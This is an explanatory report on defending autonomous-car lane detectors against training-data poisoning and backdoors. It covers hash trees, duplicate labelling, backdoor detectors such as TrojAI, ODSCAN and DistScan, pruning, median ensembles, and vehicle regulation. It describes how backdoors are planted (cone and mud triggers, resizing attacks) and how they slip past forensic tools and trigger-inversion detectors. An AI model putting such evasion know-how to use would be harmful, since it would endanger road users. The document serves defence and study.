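The attacks on lane detectors, lidar and world models are all research demonstrations, and the prices in the agencies' guidance come from investigations of what an attacker could do. None of these works documents a confirmed poisoning of a production vehicle's training data. They don't rule one out, because none of them examined carmakers' datasets or internal records.

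A company might also fail to recognise a poisoning attack. The first sign would probably be a car steering wrongly at one spot, and many other causes would be more likely. Investigators of the Mountain View crash had the car's log and the manufacturer's help, but they never established exactly why the car steered left. To identify poisoning, they would also have needed the training images and a reliable record of who had changed them.

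Sceptics can add that an attacker has simpler ways to cause a crash. In their lidar study, Zhang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud and unfair competition between companies as motives, but a fraudster could stage a collision without poisoning any data. Poisoning is better suited to sabotaging a competitor's fleet, because every car with the same software would have the same fault.

### How one altered label changes the root hash

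Ordinary security tools can close some of the routes into a dataset. The most basic is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one pixel gives a different one. Engineers can record the code when a file arrives and recalculate it later to see whether the file has changed.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, extends this to a whole dataset. The program hashes each image with its label, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one code remains. This last code, the root hash, depends on every label in the dataset.

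The following toy example uses a rule simple enough to check by hand. To combine two numbers a and b, calculate 31a + 17b, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The dataset has four images, and each label is the position of a lane line in pixels from the left. The lowest codes combine the image's number with its label, so the code for image 1 is the remainder of 31 × 1 + 17 × 612 = 10,435, which is 56. Someone then moves the line in image 3 by 10 pixels:

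| Code | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, line at 612 | 56 | 56 |
| Image 2, line at 640 | 78 | 78 |
| Image 3, line at 655, then 665 | 73 | **49** |
| Image 4, line at 701 | 13 | 13 |
| Images 1 and 2 together | 55 | 55 |
| Images 3 and 4 together | 59 | **91** |
| Root | 89 | **51** |

The root no longer matches, and the changed codes lead to image 3. Engineers with a copy of the original codes could use such a tree to find one altered label among CULane's 88,880 training images in 17 steps.

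The toy rule is not secure, because an attacker could work out that moving the line by exactly 97 pixels leaves every code unchanged. With real hash functions, such a match is practically impossible to find. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.

### Signatures and versions

An intruder who can alter a label may also be able to recalculate the tree and store 51 as the new root. To prevent this, the person responsible for the dataset digitally signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature for 51 without the secret key.

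The NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. Each change goes into a ledger whose entries can't be edited or deleted. Before every training run, software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the company should stop the run and audit the whole database. With a signed root for each version, engineers can also tell which labels trained the network in a particular car.

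Under the guidance, the company should also store each permanently resized or cropped image as a new entry and document the change. This helps against poisoned images that look normal at full size, because a reviewer can open the smaller image that the network receives. Hashing the original would not help, because the supplier had already altered it before the carmaker calculated the first hash.

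### When the signed label is wrong

A valid signature shows that a label has not changed since it was signed, but not that the label was correct. If an annotator follows the exit line instead of the lane boundary, by mistake or on purpose, the signature on that label will still be valid. The NSA likewise says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, cannot by themselves establish that the content is true.

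Someone therefore has to check the label before signing it. The most direct way is duplicate labelling, the blind second annotation used in the label check for motorway exits. Suppose a dishonest annotator mislabels 20 images and the company sends a random 10% of all images to a second annotator. The chance that at least one of the 20 is among them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a second annotator independently labels a random 10% of the images, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample includes at least one of 50 mislabelled images. The company pays for about 10% more labelling. The second annotator should work for a different firm, because two people at the same firm may follow the same faulty instructions or the same dishonest manager. Reviewers also need to see who made each disputed label, so that when they find one planted error they can check that annotator's other labels.

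Hashes and duplicate labels catch different problems:

| What goes wrong | Signed hash tree | Second label from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder moves a line after signing | Catches it | Misses it if the second check came earlier |
| An annotator mislabels before signing | Misses it | Catches it if the image is in the sample |
| A vendor sends an image that changes when it shrinks | Misses it | Misses it unless the annotator sees the small version |
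| A poisoned labelling model writes the same error many times | Misses it | Catches it if a person makes the second label |
| An employee alters the training code | Misses it | Misses it |

Separation of duties covers some of the gaps. The person who labels an image should not be able to approve it, and the approver should not be able to edit it. A third person can hold the signing key, and changes to the training code can require a second engineer's approval. A dishonest employee then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. This works only if approvers check what they approve, and someone who approves thousands of labels a day may barely look at them.

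### Supplier checks and ISO/SAE 21434

A carmaker cannot watch a supplier's staff directly, so it relies on contracts, certificates and audits. The NSA suggests requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a supplier that has never looked for poisoned images can sign truthfully. In an audit, the carmaker can request further evidence, such as records of who labelled each image and the results of duplicate labelling. It can also mix in images whose correct labels it already knows, which tests annotators' general accuracy but would not expose one who deliberately mislabels only a rare object.

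ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives carmakers a way to decide how much protection is worthwhile. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate each attack by its possible harm and its feasibility. One method for rating feasibility is based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack would require. The standard also requires carmakers and suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which security tasks.

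The standard covers vehicles' electronic systems in general and has no instructions for checking a lane label, so a carmaker has to decide for itself whether to treat the training set as needing protection. If it does, it can use the standard's method to judge each route of attack separately, rather than rely on a general argument about access. An annotator who mislabels existing images needs little expertise, no special equipment and only the access that comes with the job. A car owner trying to poison an end-to-end model needs many staged drives and cannot control which clips the developer keeps. Both attacks could make a car leave its lane, but the annotator's deserves the higher feasibility rating and therefore the stronger controls.

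## Whether checks before release find planted data

Even with access controls and duplicate labels, some poisoned images may get into a training set. A carmaker can check the data for them before training or check the trained network for a backdoor. Security researchers doubt that either works, partly because the backdoors in the lane studies survived the clean-up methods tried on them. But many of the best-known methods were designed for networks that sort pictures into classes, not for lane detectors.

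### Why an infected network passes an ordinary test

A test score averages the errors over all the test images. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor adds nothing to the average, however badly the car would steer with the trigger in view. If the trigger appeared in three of TuSimple's 2,782 test images, a detector that failed completely on all three would lose about 0.1 points. The difference between two of the LaneATT detectors described earlier was larger than that, and the poisoned one scored higher.

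If one vendor supplied both the training and the test images, the test labels can have the same fault as the training labels, as with ordinary labelling errors. Test images from a separate vendor avoid this problem, but they still need to show the trigger for the test to find the planted data.

Developers can add objects to test scenes and see whether the detected lines move. This would expose a backdoor that responds to any traffic cone. However, the backdoor that Han and colleagues planted responds only to two cones in a particular arrangement and place, so a test with a single cone would probably miss it. Testing 50 kinds of object one at a time in 20 positions takes 1,000 scenes, which is manageable, but testing pairs of different objects in those positions takes 465,500.

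### What human reviewers find

Suppose that 100 of a dataset's 100,000 images are poisoned and reviewers check 1,000 images chosen at random. By the sampling rule used earlier for labels, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A reviewer also has to recognise it. If reviewers recognise only 5% of the poisoned images they look at, an illustrative figure, the chance of a find falls to

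1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Checking more images helps, but slowly:

| Images reviewed | Chance of a find if reviewers recognise all poisoned images | Chance if they recognise 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 14% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 59,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 99.4% |

At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 164 hours to check 59,000 images, or a month of full-time work. A carmaker could afford that. But if an attacker needs roughly the same number of images whatever the size of the dataset, as the language-model experiments suggest, those 100 images could be enough in a dataset of 10 million. Reviewers would then have to check 5.9 million images for the same 95% chance, which would take one person nine or ten years of full-time work.

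The recognition rate therefore matters as much as the sample size, and it depends on what reviewers look for. Mud and traffic cones are common on roads, so a reviewer looking for odd objects would overlook most of the triggers in the lane studies. A lane label that bends left on a road that bends right is much easier to notice if the software draws it over the image.

Finding one planted image is useful only if the reviewer reports it as a possible attack instead of just correcting the label. Engineers can then search the dataset for other images with the same object and check whether their labels are wrong in the same way. That search would take an afternoon in CULane, where few images show anything like a cone.

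### Checking the image the network receives

In all the attacks on lane detectors described earlier, the label does not match the lanes in the image the network receives. In some, the attacker bends, shifts or deletes the label. In the resizing attack, the label is correct for the full-size image, but the image shows a different road once the software shrinks it. A developer can therefore look for all of these attacks by comparing labels with the resized images, without knowing the trigger.

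The simplest check is to save the resized images, draw the resized labels on them and show them to reviewers. Resizing usually happens inside the training software, but a developer controls that software and can easily save the resized images.

Software can also look for images that change too much when they are shrunk. Suppose each new pixel replaces 16 old ones, all with a brightness of 200, and the resizing method reads only one of them. If someone darkens that pixel to 40, the new pixel will also have a brightness of 40. A method that averages all 16 gives (15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190. An ordinary photograph looks much the same under both methods, so a large difference across many pixels is a reason to inspect the image.

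Training on the averaged version would also weaken the attack, because an attacker would have to change many of the 16 pixels, which a person could see at full size. None of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined resized images this way. They suggest comparing images before and after resizing, and randomly cropping or rotating them before resizing so that the attacker cannot predict which pixels the resizing will use, but they tested neither idea. They also warn that more complex resizing may lose useful detail, and that choosing a method at random helps little because an attacker can plant images made for several methods.

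They tested whether median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, could undo such tampering. In their example, the filtered image still differed from the clean one and still contained the trigger.

For larger datasets, a second lane detector can check every label against the resized image and list the biggest disagreements first. Penquitt and colleagues' best method for finding missing boxes worked in a similar way. If a lane version had even an independent 10% chance of recognising each of 100 poisoned images, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 30,000. The second detector must be trained on data that the developer trusts, because if it has learned the same backdoor, its output will match the false labels.

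Neither Han and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report testing this kind of comparison. It would also flag many ordinary labelling errors, and the poisoned images might not stand out among them because a deleted line looks just like one that an annotator forgot.

### Image forensics and vision-language models

Forensic software looks for signs that someone has edited or generated a picture, such as unnatural texture or traces left by an image generator. It needs neither labels nor a trained lane detector, but it works only if tampering leaves the kinds of traces it was trained to detect.

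Liao and colleagues found no backdoor detectors made for lane detection, so they tested three general forensic tools on their own poisoned images and on copies of earlier attacks. UniDetection uses features from a model trained on images and text, LGrad maps local irregularities, and DIRE is designed to detect images made by diffusion models, which DBALD also uses. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each tool detected.

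| Tool | BadLANE mud, CULane | DBALD, CULane | BadLANE mud, TuSimple | DBALD, TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDetection | 59.31% | 2.72% | 35.60% | 0.23% |
| LGrad | 9.17% | 1.76% | 4.23% | 0.51% |
| DIRE | Not reported | 0.56% | Not reported | 0.04% |

UniDetection worked fairly well on the shapeless mud patches of BadLANE, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but not on DBALD. DIRE also failed, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the small size of the edited area, because most of each picture is still an ordinary photograph. They suspect LGrad did badly because nobody had adapted it to driving scenes. UniDetection also detected only 6.27% of CULane images with pasted traffic cones, though Liao and colleagues consider the cones easy for a person to see.

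False alarms limit even the best of these results. All three tools were more than 90% accurate on clean images, so they could wrongly flag almost one in ten. With 100 BadLANE images among 100,000, UniDetection would flag about 59 poisoned images and possibly close to 10,000 clean ones. A person would still have to examine every flagged image, although the share of poisoned images among them would be about six times that in the full set.

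Liao and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It detected only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud, but the task was harder than it had to be. A cone on a road is not unusual, and they do not describe giving the model the labels, so it probably could not have detected that a labelled line was in the wrong place.

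### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

A classifier gives each image one answer from a fixed list, such as "stop sign". Several well-known defences depend on that list.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers by calculating, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to that class. Suppose a network recognises 43 types of road sign. The pattern might have to cover a large part of the picture for 42 of them, but only an area the size of a sticker for the other. That class is then an outlier, and its small pattern is probably close to the trigger.

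Another defence, STRIP, tests one image at a time. It blends the image with several clean ones and records the class the network predicts for each blend. These predictions normally vary, but if the image contains a trigger, the network tends to predict the attacker's chosen class every time. Unusually consistent predictions therefore suggest a backdoor.

Han and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse or STRIP because lane detectors output coordinates rather than classes. A wrong output can shift a line any distance to the left or right, bend it at any angle or omit it, so Neural Cleanse would have no fixed list of wrong answers to compare. Blending two road pictures for STRIP puts two sets of lane lines in one image, so even a sound network has no single correct answer.

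A developer could adapt Neural Cleanse by searching for a small pattern that moves the detected lines by, say, half a metre. But such patterns also exist for networks trained on clean data, as attacks with painted roads show. The developer would have to decide how small a pattern must be to count as suspicious, probably by running the same search on similar networks trained on trusted data.

### TrojAI and the search for triggers

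The largest effort to find backdoors in finished networks was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which research teams submitted software that had to tell networks with backdoors from clean ones. The contests covered image classification, object detection, language models and other tasks. Finding the poisoned images was outside the programme's original scope, because many organisations receive a finished network without its training data.

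Two approaches to finding backdoors are weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's internal numbers without running it on any images. It is fast, but works best on small networks for which the developer has known examples to compare. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, searches for a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach.

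The contests score detection methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen infected network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Trigger inversion reached 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors, the rounds closest to lane detection.

Much of that success came from ODSCAN, which a team led from Purdue University developed for object detectors. A detector produces many boxes per image, each of which could change to any class, and existing methods needed 50 hours on average to check one network, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, such as cats that the network might mislabel as dogs. It then places a trial patch near the objects and adjusts it until their boxes change class, concentrating on the boxes that respond most. On 594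 networks, about half of them infected, it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for methods adapted from classification.

Clean networks cause difficulties here as well. ODSCAN found patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half the time, while the patches it reconstructed for real backdoors often worked only 50–70% of the time. Because these rates overlap, it also compares how confident the network is. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses in clean networks "natural Trojans", which arise when a network learns a misleading shortcut from its data, for instance that cows stand on grass. Finding one would be worthwhile for road safety even though nobody planted it.

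Many detectors also did poorly outside the contest round they were built for. The test team ran submissions from three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's software did well on its own round but badly on the others, although another team's entries worked more widely as the programme went on. Trigger inversion also relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and one of the programme's teams showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade it.

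### A backdoor that affects the whole scene

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on backdoors that affect every object in view, by making all objects disappear, creating many false ones or giving every object the same wrong class. ODSCAN classified every network as clean. Half of them were infected, so it scored 50% in all 12 comparisons. ODSCAN looks for one class turning into another, and these attacks don't follow that pattern. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch of solid colour, but some of the triggers were patterned.

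This failure matters for lane detection because BadLANE and most of DBALD's attacks shift or erase every line in the picture. In that respect, they are more like a backdoor that affects the whole scene than one that makes a model label a cat as a dog.

Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, checks for a backdoor without looking for the trigger. An object detector first produces many tentative boxes and then discards most of them. In a clean network, the classes of the tentative boxes occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. If 30% of the labelled objects were cars, about 30% of the tentative boxes should be cars. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor changes these proportions even on images without the trigger. DistScan measures the difference and flags the network if it exceeds a threshold.

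| Method | Accuracy over the settings it could handle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | 97.0% | 91.7–100% |
| MIA, which compares two parts of the same detector | 68.5% | 50–88.9% |
| ODSCAN | 50% | 50% |

The test covered 288 networks. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same networks they were testing, which inflates the scores. They also included only infected networks that failed almost completely when the trigger was present, and a weaker backdoor might change the proportions less. On 360 more networks with other attacks and designs, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

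DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. It ignores boxes with confidence scores below a very low limit. When Wang and colleagues raised that limit from 0.05% to 0.1%, DistScan's accuracy for one type of detector on one dataset fell from 95% to 68%. A carmaker would have to find the right setting for its own network without knowing whether the network was infected.

The method does not apply directly to lane detectors, which usually have no mix of object classes to compare. However, anchor-based detectors such as LaneATT score many candidate lines before choosing a few, so a developer could compare the positions of those candidates with the positions of the labels. It is unclear whether this would reveal a backdoor, which barely changes the final lines on clean images but might change the candidates the detector rejects.

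### Outliers inside the network

Checks on internal features are based on the idea that a model processes a poisoned image differently from a clean image that gets the same answer. For example, a sign classifier may answer "speed limit" for both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but the two images activate different neurons. If a developer records the neuron activity for every training image labelled "speed limit", the images with stickers may form a small separate group.

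This works only if the developer compares images that should look alike to the network. A classifier's labels group images this way, but lane coordinates don't. A developer could group the images by curvature, road type and light, but an unusual group might then contain wet roads or tunnels rather than poisoned images. Removing every outlier would therefore discard some of the most useful images in the dataset.

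A TrojAI team from the research institute SRI trained a network to distinguish clean images from triggered ones. The software compares the tested network's internal activity for one image with its activity for up to 300 reference images. It was 90% accurate on street-sign classifiers, and 81% accurate with a single reference image. But the team had trained it on networks with known backdoors and images with known triggers. A carmaker could build such examples for lane detection, which would give it a check for the kinds of backdoor it had included.

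Related software identifies which parts of an image most influence a model's output. In a classifier, a small patch that outweighs the rest of the image is suspicious. Reese and colleagues caution that the method may not suit object detection or segmentation, where triggers usually stand out less.

### Pruning and retraining

Some developers may prefer to clean every network without first testing whether it has a backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, then retrains the rest. It relies on the backdoor using neurons that the normal task does not need. Retraining on clean data without pruning relies on the network gradually losing its response to the trigger.

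Liao and colleagues tried both on a poisoned LaneATT detector trained on CULane, where the planted error shifted the lane lines sideways. They removed neurons from the last image-processing layer, which has 512 neurons.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.19% | 74.20% |
| Retraining on clean data, 50 passes | 63.68% | Not reported |
| Removing 50 neurons | 73.67% | Not reported |
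| Removing 400 neurons | 15.87% | 21.19% |

Retraining may have worked better than it appears. An attack using a white square in the corner scored 47.36% with the same detector and the same planted error. If that is the score of a failed attack, retraining removed about two-fifths of the backdoor's effect, which is still not enough for use in a car.

The pruning result is worse than the low attack success suggests. Attack success counts lane points near the planted false position, so a network that finds hardly any lines also scores low. At 21% clean accuracy, the detector no longer works, so its low score does not show that pruning specifically removed the backdoor. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in SCNN, where light pruning left the backdoor working and heavier pruning damaged performance on both clean and triggered images.

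Both studies come from people who had designed an attack and wanted to show that it was hard to stop, so they had little reason to adjust a defence until it worked. That does not make their figures wrong, but a team trying to protect lane detectors might have used a better pruning method, more retraining or both. Liao and colleagues' results also cover only one detector and one planted error.

TrojAI's results for street-sign classifiers show that pruning can do harm even when there is no backdoor. A simple version cut attack success to 24%, but clean accuracy afterwards was 71% for infected networks and 51% for uninfected ones. SRI's software did much better when it corrected the networks' internal activity instead of removing neurons. Attack success fell to 7%, and clean accuracy was at least 96% for both kinds of network. The software again relied on what it had learned from known backdoors.

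A backdoor is easier to remove when the developer knows its trigger. FeatureRE, another TrojAI method, reconstructs triggers in image classifiers and uses them to repair the network. Its creators report that it identified infected networks with 93% accuracy and cut the attack success rate to 0.26% without reducing accuracy on clean images. In lane detection, finding one poisoned image could reveal the trigger and similarly make removal easier. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

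### Training methods with a proven bound

All the methods described so far can fail against an attack their designers did not foresee. Other training methods set a mathematical limit on how much a few bad images can affect the model, whatever those images contain. Reese and colleagues mention one, randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training so that small changes to the data have less influence. They see such methods as a way out of the cycle in which attackers break each new defence.

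A simpler version, which suits coordinates, is to divide the dataset into 101 parts by a rule fixed in advance, train a separate lane detector on each part, and use the median of their 101 positions for each lane point. A poisoned image can affect only the detector trained on its part. With 20 poisoned images, at least 81 detectors are trained without any.

The median of the 101 positions, ordered from left to right, is the 51st. If all 20 infected detectors put the line far to the left, the median is the 31st of the 81 clean positions, and if they all put it far to the right, it is the 51st. The median therefore always lies between these two clean positions, near the middle of the clean detectors' range. This holds for any trigger and any false label, and some protection remains up to 50 poisoned images.

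The price is that each detector learns from much less data:

| Dataset | Training images | Images per detector |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 3,626 | About 36 |
| CULane | 88,880 | About 880 |
| A set the size of the 2015 highway dataset | 616,000 | About 6,100 |

Thirty-six images are far too few to train a detector, but 6,100 is more than TuSimple's whole training set. The method therefore becomes more practical as datasets grow, as long as the number of poisoned images stays small. To withstand 300 poisoned images, a developer would need at least 601 detectors, each trained on about 1,000 of the 616,000 images.

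Running so many detectors in a car is also difficult. UltraFast processes just over 300 frames a second in published tests, so the same hardware could run about 15 copies on a camera recording 20 frames a second. Those copies would protect against at most seven poisoned images. A developer could instead run the full group of detectors before release to find training labels that disagree with the detectors' median output.

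The bound limits only the effect of the poisoned images. If most annotators followed the wrong line at motorway exits, the clean detectors would follow it too. The bound also fails if a poisoned labelling model has written thousands of false labels, because those labels would reach every part.

### What a clean result allows a carmaker to claim

If reviewers find no poisoned images in a random sample of 1,000, and would have recognised any that were there, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the images are poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000, that means up to about 300 could be poisoned. If reviewers would have recognised only 5% of poisoned images, up to about 6,000 could be. Han and colleagues needed 20 poisoned images for their attack, though their dataset was much smaller.

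The claim therefore depends on how often reviewers recognize poisoned images, which the carmaker has to measure. It can mix known poisoned images into the reviewers' work, count how many they find, and remove all the test images before training. If reviewers find 12 of 20 images with bent labels, the rate for bent labels is about 60%, with a wide margin of error. The test doesn't measure the rate for images that change when they are shrunk unless it includes some of those.

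A check on the finished network has the same limits. Suppose software detects 90% of infected networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Infected networks pass 10% of the time and clean ones 90%, so a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by nine. If the odds were one in 1,000 before the check, they are about one in 9,000 afterwards. But that 90% may come from tests on a different kind of attack. ODSCAN passed every network with a scene-wide backdoor and every clean one, so a pass did not change the odds of that kind of backdoor.

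Passing several checks adds less confidence than it seems to if they all miss the same attack. Natural-looking mud can get past a forensic tool, a vision-language model and a reviewer looking for odd objects, all because it looks like part of the road. Comparing labels with the resized images adds more confidence because it doesn't depend on how the trigger looks.

After these checks, a carmaker can state which kinds of poisoning it looked for, how many images it checked and how often the checks found known examples, but it cannot claim that the network has no backdoor.

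## Whether outside authorities should inspect the data

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a car without showing anyone its training labels or its safety case. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold and can ask for the evidence behind the carmaker's claims. However, the rules the authority works from contain little about training data.

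### Judging the results or looking inside

One argument for self-certification is speed. According to a document on artificial intelligence in cars summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network is a new software version and needs fresh validation and a controlled update under United Nations (UN) rules. If a developer released a version every month and an authority took six weeks to review each one, every version would be outdated before its review was finished.

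Delay also does harm if the new system is safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week and have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Keeping a fleet of that size off the road for three months would add about 160 injury crashes if human drivers covered the same miles. But this estimate holds only if the cars are safer, which the review is supposed to establish.

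Developers also want regulators to judge results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, told the US regulator NHTSA that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety.

Supporters of approval before sale reply that some faults, such as backdoors, are invisible from outside.

Judging only by results is also slow, a problem that Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap". In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor missed no pedestrians, another missed one and the third missed two. From these counts, they estimate that the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing only whether the car stops would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

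The hundredfold saving holds only if the three sensors fail independently, so an inspector would have to ask, for example, whether the same annotators labelled the data for all of them.

The other argument for approval is that a company that certifies itself is under commercial pressure. It decides whether its own evidence is good enough, often with a launch date approaching. Approval reduces this problem but does not remove it, because European carmakers pay the organisation that tests the car and can choose which country's authority to apply to.

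### The United Nations regulations

Many countries with type approval use regulations from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals under it. The EU adopts these regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025).

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has processes for managing security risks, including those from suppliers. An annex lists threats such as hacked servers and tampered updates, but not poisoned training data. Carmakers must also consider other relevant threats, so an authority could ask how a company protects its labels, but it is not required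 to inspect the dataset.

UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in the same month, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The car must stay in its lane during tests, and the original version requires its sensors to reach at least 46 m ahead. The authority also audits the carmaker's safety concept. The carmaker submits a formal set of documents and keeps its confidential analyses, but it must let the authority inspect those analyses, for instance at the carmaker's offices. An inspector could therefore read an analysis of the training data if the carmaker had made one.

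UN Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 systems since September 2024. Manufacturers must pass scenario tests that focus on driver monitoring and the safe return of control, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). This focus makes sense if an attentive driver will correct for a wrongly detected lane line, but it gives an inspector little reason to ask how the network learned to detect lane lines.

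The newest rules cover automated driving systems in general, including cars without a driver. The forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN regulation for countries with type approval and a parallel global technical regulation that countries with self-certification can also use.

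The UN regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The two texts rely more on a safety case, an audited management system and reports from cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This could lead authorities to examine training data, because a safety case that depends on accurate labels needs evidence about them. However, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) has no separate item for training data in its summary of the global text's main provisions. Much will depend on guidance on what counts as evidence, which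 the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### European Union type approval and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles that operate within a fixed area, along a fixed route or in a car park. It took effect in September 2022, and the current version dates from March 2026. Level 3 cars with a driver come under UN Regulation 157 instead.

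The 2022 text requires the car to detect road markings and recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain. The manufacturer must show that the car poses no greater risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The manufacturer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful drivers.

The application form has entries for sensors, maps, the safety concept, the choice of test scenarios and the uncertainty of the results, but none for training data. The car must record events such as collisions together with its software version, so investigators can link a crash to a software release. They can link it to particular labels only if the company has kept a record of which labels were used to train that release.

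An approval authority can ask for more than the form contains. The EU's general type-approval law of 2018 gives authorities access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary. Legislators wrote it with engine software in mind, after carmakers cheated in emissions tests, and it does not mention training data.

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, comes much closer to a dataset requirement. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The article also covers labelling and cleaning. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

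These duties do not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 excludes products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, since the summer of 2026, the Commission has had to "take into account" the requirements when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, and that wording lets it adapt or weaken them. Until a vehicle rule includes the requirements, a carmaker does not breach Article 10 even if its training data is badly mislabelled.

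### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. A company will need authorisation before its cars may drive themselves. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also lets the government demand information from authorised companies and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information. These powers could cover a training set, but the Act has no rule about what one must include.

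In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a vehicle model before a company can sell it. Mandatory standards for cybersecurity, software updates and data recording in automated cars have applied to new models since 1 January 2026. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft standard for Level 2 that combines driving tests with checks of company documents, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. Level 3 cars need special permission under a pilot scheme from November 2023. The ministry approved the first two models in December 2025, each for specified roads.

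Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China also helped lead the work on the global technical regulation. China's representative told the UN working group that the country's own rule for automated driving builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The data recording standard covers what the car stores while driving. Those records can help explain a crash, but they do not show an inspector which labels the network learned from.

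### The United States

The American system dates from a 1966 law and requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can test and certify their own vehicles. No federal standard sets an error rate for lane detection or its training data. The government was also trying to reduce the number of rules, and in January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

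Since June 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or automated driving systems. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue a streamlined version of this reporting for three years. A crash report can alert the agency to a problem, but it does not describe how the network was trained.

NHTSA can check a certification as soon as the cars are on the road. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the inquiry NHTSA opened that day into the process and technical data behind the car's certification. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to such a car. The federal standards set no requirements for training data, so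 even a perfect certification would leave the labels unexamined.

The United States helped write the global technical regulation but is not required to adopt it. NHTSA expects countries to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why they cannot.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to hand over

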